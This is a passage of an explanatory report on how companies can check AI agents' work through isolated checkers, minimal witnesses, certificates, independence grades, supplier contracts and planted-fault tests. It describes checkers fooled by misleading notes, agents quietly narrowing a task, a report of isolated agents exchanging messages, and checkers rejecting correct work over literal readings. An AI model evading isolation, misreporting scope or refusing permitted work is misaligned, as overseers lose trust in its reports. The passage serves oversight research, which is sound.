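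Some actions are still right after the evidence for them has stopped being true. A security certificate stolen yesterday should be revoked today even if the thief has gone. He and Yu have operators specify in advance which kinds of action need a fresh check at the last moment. Their first version let the program requesting an action decide whether it needed the check, and in one incident an action went ahead in response to a brief overload that had already passed. After they made the check compulsory, the gate blocked that action.

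Lost replies cause a similar problem, because the actor has no confirmation that its action took effect. In the live study, each request had an identifier, and when the service received a request it had already handled, it returned the earlier reply without acting again. This prevented duplicate actions for all 96 repeated requests. An insurer's agent could use the same method to resume sending letters after an outage.

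### When sharing the evidence is reasonable

There is a good case for gathering evidence only once. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes Sauron, a system that judges an agent's work against a list of criteria. Sauron groups criteria that need the same evidence, collects that evidence in one investigation, and gives a separate verdict on each criterion. In one example, the agent reported $1,147 of spending at Amazon, but the total in the user's account data was $1,832.48. Reading that data once helps Sauron check both the total and whether the agent consulted the account before reporting it.

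Sharing one investigation across criteria saved money without reducing accuracy. When the researchers gave each criterion its own investigation, the cost rose by 63% and the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95. On 2,586 criteria that people had also judged, Sauron scored 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest rival, and cost 23% less.

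Sauron still checks whether the evidence supports each claim, using a separate model call that sees only the claim and the passage it cites, not the investigator's reasoning. Removing these checks cut the cost by 40% but lowered the F1 score by 0.03. This suggests that a company should look for savings in repeated searches before cutting the claim checks.

These results don't show that sharing evidence is safe when the source is wrong. Under Sauron's instructions, the final state of the system counts as the truth, and *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* acknowledges that its method depends on reliably recorded evidence. If the account data had omitted a purchase, separate investigations of the same data would have repeated the error and cost more.

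Sharing evidence is therefore most reasonable when the record itself is under review. When a model is checking whether a report contains a certain total, the report is the best evidence, and a second copy adds nothing. Sharing also makes sense when mistakes are easy to reverse.

For other decisions, a company can estimate whether a separate source is worth its price. Suppose the source costs an extra five cents per decision, the shared record is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and the source would prevent 75% of the resulting errors. Leaving aside false alarms, it is worth its price if an error costs more than $0.05/(0.001 × 0.75), or about $67. A mistake in a draft spending report may cost less than that, but losing the only backup of a customer database would cost far more.

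A company can also combine the two approaches. The backup checker has to establish that the April copy is of the right database, newer than the March copy, and complete. It could get the evidence for all three verdicts by inspecting the storage system directly once, provided that the actor based its conclusion on a different source.

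## Limiting what the checker sees: context isolation and minimal witnesses

A checker with its own evidence can still go wrong if it also reads the actor's account. In the experiments with misleading notes, some checkers inspected the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to a decision somebody else had supposedly made. A company can reduce this risk by giving the checker less to read. Context isolation keeps the actor's reasoning, trace and conclusions out of the checker's context. A minimal witness replaces the actor's account of a claim with the smallest record that lets the checker test the claim.

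### Starting from the original request

Suppose the insurer's manager asks for all 5,000 renewal letters, but the agent's plan describes the job as writing only to the 4,800 customers with complete addresses. The agent then reports that the job is complete. A checker that reads the plan and the report may look for 4,800 letters instead of 5,000.

To isolate the checker, the company opens a new session with no conversation history and no access to any memory the agent can write to. It gives the checker the manager's own words instead of the agent's restatement, and the mailing service's list of accepted letters instead of the agent's report. Before opening the list, the checker writes down that a complete job requires 5,000 accepted letters, one for each customer, which stops it from adjusting the standard to fit the work.

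*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides checking among six roles, each played by a language model with no memory of the other roles' conversations. One role writes the acceptance criteria from the task statement and basic information about the starting files. It has no tools and can't see the actor's trace, answer or finished files, so the actor can't narrow the task to something easier, such as passing the supplied tests. Other roles then decide how to check each criterion, run the checks and review the results. Finally, an ordinary program works out the verdict, so no single model can approve the work by itself.

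Isolation keeps the actor's errors from reaching the checker, but it does not fix errors in the evidence they both read. In the backup example, a perfectly isolated checker that looked in the same inventory would still have approved the deletion.

### Tests written without seeing the code

In software, one agent can write the code while another writes tests from the same specification. The tester can't pick up a mistaken assumption from code it has never read. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes such a system at the authors' company, HireNimbus, which runs websites, booking and payments for small service firms. The builder and the tester have separate job inputs and queues and share no conversation history. Over three to four weeks, the system produced 17 features and caught five bugs or gaps before the code went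 in.

Sengupta and colleagues concede that "this is not formal independence". The two models may have similar training data or receive the same incomplete specification. In one payments feature with an incomplete specification, the code passed its tests in two rounds but later turned out to calculate some bills wrongly. It did not deduct deposits that customers had paid outside the payment service, and it did not apply discounts correctly. The specification covered neither rule, so the builder left them out and the tester did not test for them. A tester from another vendor would have received the same specification.

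Early drafts of specifications at HireNimbus also included requirements that nobody had requested, and later agents treated them as mandatory, so the company added a second pass to remove them. When a test fails, the system first determines whether the code broke a clear requirement, the specification was incomplete or ambiguous, or the test environment caused the failure. If the specification was at fault, the company corrects it before the builder tries again. All of this comes from the company's account of its own product, with no comparison group, so it does not show how many extra errors the separation caught.

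Giving the tester facts from elsewhere can reduce its dependence on the specification. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes instruction files to help agents with unfamiliar tasks. An isolated session writes tests for these files using the task description, the working environment and outside reference material. A test might check for the known number of rows in a public dataset or the output format given in a function's documentation. The session has no access to the benchmark's own tests, but its tests covered 88.9% of what the benchmark's tests were meant to check.

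This approach works best when the missing facts are public. HireNimbus's tester would not have learned how a particular plumber records cash deposits by searching the web.

### Matching the evidence to the requirement

Some requirements concern the actor's conduct, and a checker can't judge those without the trace. Xu therefore proposes least-privilege judging, which decides what the checker sees separately for each requirement. Whoever writes a requirement also labels it with the type of evidence that can settle it, and a program passes only that evidence to the checker. The checker would get the video frames for "the woman drinks from the mug" and the trace for "the agent wrote a plan before generating the clip".

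The right label isn't always obvious, because evidence that looks good can mislead the checker. Xu gave Qwen3-VL-8B pairs of film shots that were supposed to show the same person, with a production log note stating that the second shot reused the character from the first. The model accepted all 17 pairs that did not match, compared with 47% without the note. Under least-privilege judging, the checker would receive frames from both shots but not the note.

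The table shows the results when Xu applied the method to the simulated repair loop with 36 failed clips. Generating one clip counts as 1 unit.

| Checker | What it saw | Failed clips accepted at first check | Final clips that really showed the event | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 72% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 14% | 86% | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 25% | 75% | 1.00 |
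| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 8% | 92% | 1.53 |

The cost roughly tripled with the smaller checker and rose by about half with the larger one. But the cost per correct clip, meaning one that showed the event, stayed at about 1.29 units with the smaller checker (0.36/0.28 before and 1.11/0.86 after). With the larger checker, it rose from about 1.33 to 1.66 units, probably because that model also rejects some good clips.

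Removing the frames from questions about conduct did little harm. Without them, the 8B model scored the same on three of four such questions and four points lower on the fourth, a difference that could easily be chance with 70 clips per question.

Least-privilege judging can't remove a message that is part of the work itself, such as subtitles in video frames. Xu used text-recognition software to find and blur subtitles, which cut false approvals under a misleading subtitle from 50% to 14%, the same rate as with no subtitle. Blurring captions would not hide a whiteboard in the scene that spells out the plan. Code comments are a similar problem, because a checker that reads the code also reads the actor's explanations of it.

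The checker also still makes its own mistakes, which is why 14% and 8% of failed clips got through. The method also depends on correct labels. Xu suggests that the planning model could add them when it breaks a request into a checklist, but if it mislabeled a question about the result as one about the trace, the checker would answer it from the log.

Sun and colleagues apply a similar rule. Each criterion specifies whether it concerns the delivered result or only the record of what the actor did, and entries in the record can neither prove nor disprove a claim about the result. In the backup example, a line in the actor's trace calling the April backup "complete" would not count as evidence.

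### Minimal witnesses

Least-privilege judging limits the kind of evidence a checker receives, while a minimal witness also limits the amount. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime. A page of reasoning might contain a subtle mistake, but the factors 83 and 97 prove the claim, because anyone can multiply them and get 8,051. The proof holds regardless of who found the factors or whether that person is usually right.

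Computer scientists have long used this idea. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence that a simpler program can check. Proof-carrying code applies the idea to software from untrusted sources. The program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) traces this technique to a 1997 paper by Necula. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) calls the pattern "untrusted producer, trusted checker" and uses it for mathematical arguments that a language model proposes.

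"Minimal witness" does not appear to have a settled meaning in AI oversight, and researchers use even "witness" in different ways. Zhu and Xu use it to mean a counterexample that anyone can recheck. In cryptography, it often means the secret data that makes a claim true.

In the backup example, the actor claims that a newer, complete copy of the customer database exists. The actor's full trace might run to hundreds of lines, including its plan, the dashboard's output and an explanation of why the April backup makes the March one unnecessary. A checker that read it all would learn how the actor reached its conclusion, but all of the trace's information about the April backup comes from the same stale inventory.

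Because the checker does the rest of the checking itself, a witness for this claim needs to include only the April file's identifier and its checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file's contents change.

| What the checker does | Problems this can reveal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the storage system for the file with that identifier | The file is gone | Whether the file is intact and holds the right data |
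| Computes the file's checksum and compares it with the recorded one | The file is damaged or somebody has replaced it | Whether the backup was any good to begin with |
| Restores the file to an empty test system and queries the result | The data is incomplete, older than the March copy or from another database | Whether the file will still exist when the deletion runs |

The first step would have been enough here. If the actor had instead supplied the identifier of a different database's backup, only the test restore would have revealed the mistake. The checker can therefore use the actor's identifier without trusting that it is the right one.

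The recorded checksum should come from the program that made the backup. If the actor computed it from an already damaged file, the checker would get the same checksum and find nothing wrong.

One can test whether a witness is minimal by removing each item in turn and seeing whether the checker can still settle the claim. The dashboard's status and the actor's explanation can be removed, since they affect none of the three steps. The checksum is still useful after a successful restore because a restore can take hours. The gate can recompute the April file's checksum just before deleting the March backup, to confirm that it is still the file the checker restored.

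Some claims have no small witness. One file can prove that a newer backup exists, and one customer who received no letter can disprove the claim that all 5,000 customers received one. But confirming that claim means checking all 5,000, and no short record can show that nobody will ever need the March backup.

A witness may also contain information that the checker should not see. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights but has no right to read the worker's medical records. They prove that when judging such claims involves asking an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory, no method can check every claim without exposing the data. If the source signs its answers, then under a standard cryptographic assumption the party making the claim can prove that it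 holds suitable signed answers without showing them. The signatures do not show that the answers are correct.

### Certificates that a separate program recomputes

Zhu and Xu's ModelEquivBench is a working example of compact certificates. It tests how well language models turn word problems into mathematical formulations, which list the limits on a plan and the quantity to minimise or maximise. It runs several separate checks comparing each formulation with a reference version, such as whether both allow the same plans and whether both give the same best value.

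Suppose the reference formulation for a bakery says that the number of loaves plus the number of cakes can't exceed 40, and that there can be at most 30 loaves. The language model's version says that twice the number of loaves plus the number of cakes can't exceed 70. To prove that every plan the reference allows also obeys the new rule, it is enough to add the two original limits together:

(loaves + cakes) + loaves ≤ 40 + 30

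The certificate lists the number by which to multiply each original limit before adding them together, here 1 and 1. Finding these numbers can take a long search when there are hundreds of limits, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If the model had written 60 instead of 70, a single plan would be enough to show the error, because 30 loaves and 10 cakes obey the original limits but give a total of 70 under the new rule. To prove that two formulations allow exactly the same plans, the system needs certificates in both directions.

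A separate verifier repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions, and the system reports a result only if the verifier accepts it. If the system finds neither a certificate nor a counterexample, it returns "unknown", and a gate could send such cases to a person.

Zhu and Xu requested 346 formulations from each of three models. Of these, 49 from GPT-5.4, 35 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 from Qwen3.5 ran without error but provably differed from the reference in at least one respect. A checker that only confirmed that the code ran would have accepted all 109. The counts can't be used to rank the models, because the system could load 334 of GPT-5.4's formulations but only 156 of Claude's and 196 of Qwen's.

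Certificates can also protect correct work from being rejected. A method that compares the structure of two formulations rejected 51 pairs even though certificates showed that both formulations in each pair allowed the same plans. Some of those pairs may still have differed in what the solver had to minimise or maximise.

Counterexamples are useful in ordinary programming too. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a fast program for finding a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only rescales. The program got full marks on the benchmark's tests, but the checker tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation in the task. Anyone can confirm the error without repeating that search, by multiplying the matrix by the vector. The matrix's entries differ in size by a factor of about 10²⁴, so the fault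 may rarely matter in practice, but the task set no limit on their size.

### When a true witness proves too little

A checker can verify a witness correctly and still approve bad work if the witness supports a weaker claim than the one that matters. Suppose a model formulates a delivery scheduling problem but leaves out a rule that drivers may work at most ten hours. If today's cheapest schedule has no driver working more than eight hours, both the faulty and correct formulations give the same cost. A certificate that the costs are equal would be true but would not show that the formulations are equivalent. Zhu and Xu report each relation separately for this reason.

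The gap can also arise when somebody translates a requirement into a form that a program can check. Kommuru and colleagues warn that this translation is a common source of subtle errors in proof systems, because the program may then prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. Similarly, the bakery certificate shows that a formulation agrees with the reference, but not that the reference's author understood the bakery.

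Sometimes the evidence is sound but comes from the actor's own work. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to recover a damaged database. The checker approved a failed attempt because it tested the contents against the database the agent had repaired. In another task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document to a query. The checker, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, confirmed the answer against the wrong ranking in the agent's own record. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the checker gave only a partial verdict, that the answer matched the recorded ranking. But Terra repeated the mistake with the database, so a better model did not solve the problem entirely.

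The backup witness has a similar weakness. A successful restore proves that the April copy works, but not that the company is allowed to delete the March copy. A court might have ordered the company to keep it.

### Rejecting good work for lack of context

A checker that knows only the written requirement may apply it too literally. One task in the Agent-as-a-Verifier study named three software packages that a video-processing program could use. Both GPT-5.6 models rejected a correct solution because it also imported "sys", a module that comes with Python. A programmer would probably have read the rule as applying only to packages that don't come with Python.

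Missing records can have the same effect. In the document-ranking task, one correct attempt had a damaged trace that no longer showed the version number of a required package. Luna treated the missing number as proof that the agent had used the wrong version. Terra accepted the work because other entries showed the agent loading and using the package.

Isolation can also hide legitimate changes to the task. If the manager tells the agent halfway through to skip customers who have already renewed, a checker with only the original request will find letters missing and reject the job. The checker should therefore receive all of the manager's instructions, word for word. It may also need parts of the trace to judge the agent's conduct, as the earlier experiments with shortened traces showed.

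Sun and colleagues tested how often these problems cancel out the benefits. For each of 36 tasks, their system had to pick a successful attempt from five, at least one of which had failed. It succeeded on 30, compared with 24 for a checker that used the same model but only read and scored the traces. Two of the six misses came from checking against the actor's own work and two from reading a requirement too literally. In the other two, the system could not run the decisive test.

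The comparison may overstate the system's advantage. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and ties are more likely with a few broad verdicts than with fine-grained scores. The system could also run code and inspect files, which its rival could not, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from isolation.

The system is also slow, taking tens of minutes to check an attempt, while the rival took seconds for each comparison. An agent that could consult the system while working completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63 without it, but took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not test what the agent could do alone with that much extra time.

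### The same model in a fresh context

If isolation and better evidence help, a company might not need a second vendor to find many of the actor's errors. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) test this in *VERIHARNESS*, using the same model as both actor and checker. The model attempts each task ten times, using source files to produce reports, spreadsheets or code, and then checks the results in new sessions.

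One session examines claims on which the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors in claims they share. For example, two attempts might give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars, based on a draft report, while a third gives 120 million, based on the final report. The first session checks which report is current. The second checks the currency, which all three attempts give as dollars, and finds that the company reports in euros. A third session weighs the findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

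Across five benchmarks, the final work scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model can find its own errors. The ten attempts include alternatives that a single attempt would miss. The checker can focus on one claim instead of writing a whole report, and it can look up evidence for that claim that the actor didn't look for. It also has a library of instructions about common errors, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

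Fresh sessions account for only part of the gain. Without this procedure, the same model scored 3.5 points above a single attempt when it had access to the source files and could choose an attempt and correct it. Removing the instruction library from the full system lowered the score by about two points, and merging the first two checking sessions lowered it by 0.8. That 0.8-point drop measures the benefit of separating two kinds of checking from each other. The study does not measure the effect of hiding the actor's traces, because the checker could read them throughout.

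The method worked much less well on errors that all ten attempts shared. On a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, 34% of the claims on which all ten Opus attempts agreed were wrong. Where the ten final answers agreed, choosing among the attempts improved the score by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 points where they differed. The checker never rejected a claim that every attempt got right. But for about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct earlier result and overlooked the later mistake.

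These missed errors are a form of model-side correlation, which a fresh session with the same model does not remove. Better instructions may remove some of it. Zhang and colleagues had the model revise its instruction library after seeing which of its verdicts were wrong on practice tasks. On new tasks from two benchmarks, the model scored 6.8 and 3.7 points higher with the revised libraries than with the human-written one. One instruction the model added was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation merely because it matched the other attempts.

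### Making sure that the isolation works

A system may be less isolated than its design suggests. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, only the prompt restricted which tools each role could use, although the roles that handled evidence also ran in a sandbox without network access. The HireNimbus agents have separate conversations, but the system keeps shared records of lessons from earlier projects. These records can feed into both the specification and later reviews, so a false lesson could affect both the code and its review. Yan and colleagues had to filter their system's web searches to keep it from finding the benchmark's answers online.

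METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages. File permissions, separate accounts and separate machines give stronger protection than an instruction not to read the actor's notes, because they still work if the checker ignores the instruction.

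## Contracts, inventories and tests of independence

A company that builds its own gate can inspect the permissions and data paths itself, but one that buys its actor and checker from suppliers often can't see which search index, connector or data centre each product uses. The buyer has to get the suppliers to disclose this, then test whether the two products fail separately.

### Separate organisations with the same blind spots

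Engineers already have a standard for independent checking, IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025), which covers verification (whether a product meets its requirements) and validation (whether it does what its users need). *Definition of IV&V*, a page from Malaysia's government digital agency, Jabatan Digital Negara, gives the usual definition of independence: the organisation doing the checking is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

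Technical independence means the reviewers form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence lets them choose what to examine and report their findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence stops the developer from ending an awkward review by cutting its budget. A National Academies report describes the aim as freedom to work "without interference or restraint".

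Reviewers can meet all three conditions for independence and still make the developer's mistakes. Ghanem points out that two organisations can satisfy the conditions while licensing the same model, adapting the same base model or training on the same public data. Technical independence discourages shared tools, which could be read to include models, but reviewers can apply that rule only if they know which model the developer used. Independent reviewers can also rely on the same evidence as each other. Two firms with separate owners, staff and budgets could both consult the backup inventory and approve the deletion.

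### Grades from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three grades instead of a yes-or-no judgment. They designed the scheme for audits that involve AI agents, but its questions also suit a checker at a gate.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Model version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The system, which wrote its own account |
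| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or model provider, who can edit the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud | A provider that invents a record before signing it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, with enforceable access | No trained model and no data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

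A second copy of the actor's model in the same software gets a grade of 0 for shared components. A newer version of that model gets a 1 if it still uses the actor's tools, guardrails or hosting. Another vendor's model with its own tools gets a 2, even in the same cloud. A 3 requires a separate data path, a lineage that outsiders can verify, and a fixed program on the most important checks, normally alongside models from other vendors. If either side withholds its lineage, the grade can't exceed 1.

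For evidence, grade 2 requires signed records in a log that an outside party witnesses, so nobody can later rewrite an entry undetected. Grade 3 adds hardware that proves which program produced each record.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 overall if it ran the audited company's own model on that company's self-reported logs.

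The scheme is weak at detecting shared evidence, because only the top grade for shared components mentions the data path. The checker in the backup example came from another vendor and used another interface, so it could plausibly get a 2 while reading the same inventory as the actor. The evidence grade would not reveal the problem either. It measures protection against tampering, so a stale inventory entry could get a 3. A buyer should therefore explicitly require a separate data path.

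Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask for disclosure, alongside the grades, of whether each reading was complete, what it covered and what it left out. They cite a verification company that found its tool had stopped at its reading limit of 8,388,608 bytes for 74 web addresses. A signature on a record of a reading can be valid even if the record covers only the start of the page.

### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

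Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure comes from a model whose main inputs they chose.

The imagined audit uses a second agent from the same model family as the first. Each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a shared cause (a beta factor of 0.9). The second agent therefore catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. The audit team then reports 60% of what its agent finds:

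0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%

Nobody measured the 90% or the 60%. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the 90% figure from 80% to 95% and the 60% figure from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

In the same model, an outside firm that uses the audited system's model family detects 8.9% of faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different components and well-protected records detects 51.6%. Changing the components can plausibly matter more than changing who employs the auditor, but the size of the gap depends on the chosen inputs. Worst-case detection ranged from 0% to 51.6% among audits with an overall grade of 1, so a buyer should ask for all three grades.

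### Listing what the two models share

An inventory must record much more than vendors' names. Ghanem lists six things that an actor and a checker may share: training data, model ancestry, training methods, surrounding software and context, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying from a second vendor may change only the training methods and part of the ancestry.

To show where models share evidence, the inventory's entry for software and context should name each search index, embedding model, cache, extraction job, connector and calculation service, along with the records they read. If two suppliers buy search results from the same company, the inventory should list that company under both.

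Suppliers can leave items off the list they give the buyer, so the buyer needs other records to check it against. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest using the systems that manage identities and credentials, and the settings of the gateway that carries the models' requests. For example, an account that can open the backup inventory should have a matching entry in the list of data sources.

The list should also describe what is actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that had silently failed to load most of its rules, although its name and version were correct. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) recommends rereading the lineage after each run. If a cache or an inherited setting has joined two supposedly separate paths, the company should not record them as independent.

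*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that models increasingly write the fixed programs that check other models' work. It outlines a test that would plant bugs written by one model, then compare how many get past checking programs written by that model and by another. If the numbers differ, that would be a reason to record which model wrote each checking program and to flag a conflict of interest when the same model did the work being checked. Until someone runs the test, the case for such a rule rests on argument alone.

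### Terms for a contract

The table lists terms that a buyer could ask both suppliers to accept.

| Term | What the supplier provides | How the buyer can check | Support for the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Models, search indexes, connectors, data sources and hosts, including subcontractors' | Compare the list with credentials and gateway settings | Argument |
| Lineage fields | The origin and observation time of every tool result | Trace a sample back to the original records | Experiments that supplied correct lineage |
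| Notice of changes | A warning before any listed component changes | Compare the list with the running system | Argument |
| Separate credentials and logs | Accounts and logs that the actor can't use or edit | Try to reach them from the actor's account | Argument |
| Audit rights | Access to records and configurations | Use the right once before anything goes wrong | Argument and fieldwork |
| Planted faults | A test copy of the data path and permission to corrupt it | Run the tests described below | Experiments with planted faults, but no trial of the contract term |

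Disclosure is of little use unless the supplier also reports changes, because it can remove a safeguard after the buyer has signed. Cloudflare, for example, moved from two outside storage providers to one before its 2025 outage, a change its customers would want to know about. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) tells reviewers to assess how each proposed change affects completed checks. A buyer could similarly repeat its tests whenever either supplier changes a listed component. Zheng and colleagues recommend tying each approval to exact versions of the proposal, evidence and policy, so that it lapses if any of them changes.

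Contracts also need to set out audit rights in detail. NASA's plans must describe the reviewers' access to proprietary and classified information and how they will secure and document it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents require access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. The fieldwork they draw on, from a computational biology laboratory, supports the need for such records but does not measure how many errors audit rights would prevent.

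*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes machine-readable contracts for work done by agents, each setting a minimum standard of evidence before work begins. Every checker then declares what evidence it relied on, and no significant payment may rest on evidence below the minimum. But two checkers could meet that minimum with the same record, so the buyer should also require a minimum number of separate sources.

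### What laws and standards require

The closest legal match to these terms is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers. They must also consider whether a new contract for an important service would make them too dependent on one supplier or on several closely connected ones. Contracts for critical or important functions must include rights of access, inspection and audit.

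A bank could use that register to find a cloud provider that its actor and checker share, but DORA does not require the bank to check whether the two models read the same stale record. A bank that replaces one supplier with two may reduce its legal concentration risk while leaving both models dependent on the same evidence.

The EU's AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply. As Ghanem and Al-Bander explain, the Act also requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but it does not require the logs to reveal tampering. Some systems must be assessed by an outside body and others by the provider itself, but neither route includes a rule about components that the assessor's tools share with the system. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties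 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it governs the auditor's impartiality but does not cover shared components or protecting the evidence. They find the same gap in New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, which defines an independent auditor only by the auditor's relationships. An auditor can therefore meet both sets of rules while using the same model as the system it audits. A buyer who wants rules on shared components or evidence protection has to put them in the contract.

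### Swapping the model and the source

To test a pair of products, the buyer collects a fixed set of the actor's proposals, some safe and some unsafe. It then runs four versions of the checker on that set: the existing one, one with a different model, one with a different source, and one with both changed. Zheng and colleagues used this design in their two-by-two experiment.

| What reduces joint misses | Likely explanation | What to do next |
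|---|---|---|
| Only changing the source | The two models share faulty evidence | Keep the separate source |
| Only changing the model | The models share blind spots, or the new one is stricter | Compare how often each rejects safe work |
| Changing either one | Both problems are present | Compare the cost of each change |
| Neither change | The fault reached both sources, or the checker can't use the evidence | Look further upstream and test the checker on correct records |

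The last row is a real possibility. In the FinQA experiment, correct tables did not help checkers that were too weak for the task.

A test that changes only the model can leave a lot of dependence in place. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how strongly failures went together in pairs of agents. The association was weakest between agents from different vendors that worked in parallel, but even there the odds that one agent failed were about 18.5 times higher when the other had failed than when it had succeeded. These agents never saw each other's output, so neither could have passed on its mistakes. But both received the same missions, so some of the association may come from missions that were hard for any agent.

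### Planting faults upstream of both models

A company's past cases may contain too few shared faults for a test. If a shared record is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the company would need about 100,000 decisions to collect 100 examples. It can get them much sooner by corrupting a test copy of the data.

In the backup example, the tester would copy the storage system and its inventory, then delete the April file from the copied storage but leave the file's inventory entry in place. Both models would then work as usual. Adding a false statement to the actor's prompt could not replace this test, because the fault would not reach the checker through the shared inventory.

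The location of the fault determines which component the test examines. *FinVeriQA* (2026) changes only the number in a financial passage that is otherwise relevant and well written. It then compares checking against the corrupted passage with checking against the original. A real second source could have its own faults, so the comparison gives an upper bound on how much separate evidence could help.

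*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) plants faults in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's output into text for a model. Three checkers judged the same false answers with both misleading and clear wording from the formatter, giving 240 verdicts. The difference between the two sets of verdicts therefore measures the effect of the wording.

The tester then counts how often both models miss the same fault. Suppose the actor misses 60 of 200 planted faults and the checker, tested separately on all 200, misses 50. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 15 of the same faults (60 × 50 / 200). If they miss 40 of the same faults, something is causing them to fail together. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for methods that flag bad agent runs. One pair of methods flagged 161 runs in common, compared with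 93 expected under independence, while another pair flagged 30 in common, compared with 47 expected. The comparisons are rough because the data include four attempts at each task.

McNemar's exact test compares two versions of a check using only the faults that one version misses and the other catches. Suppose the version with shared data misses 20 faults that the version with separate data catches, and the reverse happens for 5 faults. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. *FinVeriQA* uses this test.

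A further test, which Ghanem proposes, looks for blind spots that the two models have in common:

coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the actor's errors / checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere

If the checker misses 45% of the actor's errors and 15% of errors from elsewhere, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The evidence should be correct throughout this test.

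The ratio can exceed 1 simply because planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Using another vendor's natural errors for comparison would reduce this problem. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of fault and again after every model change. The test cases should stay secret and change regularly, because someone who knows them could tune a product to pass. Ghanem reports no experiment with the ratio, so its value as a test for buyers is still unproven.

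Every test should also include cases without a fault, to expose a checker that simply rejects everything.

### How many faults a test needs

A few planted faults are enough to show that a problem exists but too few to measure it precisely. The table gives approximate results for faults that are unrelated to each other.

| Faults tested | 95% range if both models miss 60% | 95% upper limit if they never both miss |
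|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 0.7% |

About 100 faults is a reasonable minimum for each kind of fault that matters. If a gate's joint miss rate must stay below 1%, 100 faults would be too few to show that it does, even with no joint misses.

The number of faults needed to compare two setups depends on how much their false approval rates differ. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, using a separate source lowered the rate from 74% to 33%. A test with about 20 faults per setup would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Changing only the model lowered the rate to 63%, and detecting that with the same probability would take about 280 faults per setup. A small test could therefore easily detect the benefit of a new source but miss the benefit of a new model. Running both setups on the same faults usually reduces the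 number needed.

Estimating the coincident-failure ratio also takes more than a few cases. With 100 errors of each kind and miss rates of 45% and 15%, the ratio's 95% range is about 1.8 to 5.0. With 20 errors of each kind and the same miss rates, the range is about 0.95 to 9.5, which includes 1, the value expected if failures are independent.

Similar faults provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a tester makes ten versions of each of ten faults, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 cases give about as much information as 27 unrelated ones. Zheng and colleagues had only eight task templates for setting their controller's risk limit, which they considered too few for targets of 1% or 2%. Their full database guard allowed no unsafe changes in 216 trials, but the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe changes is still 1.4%.

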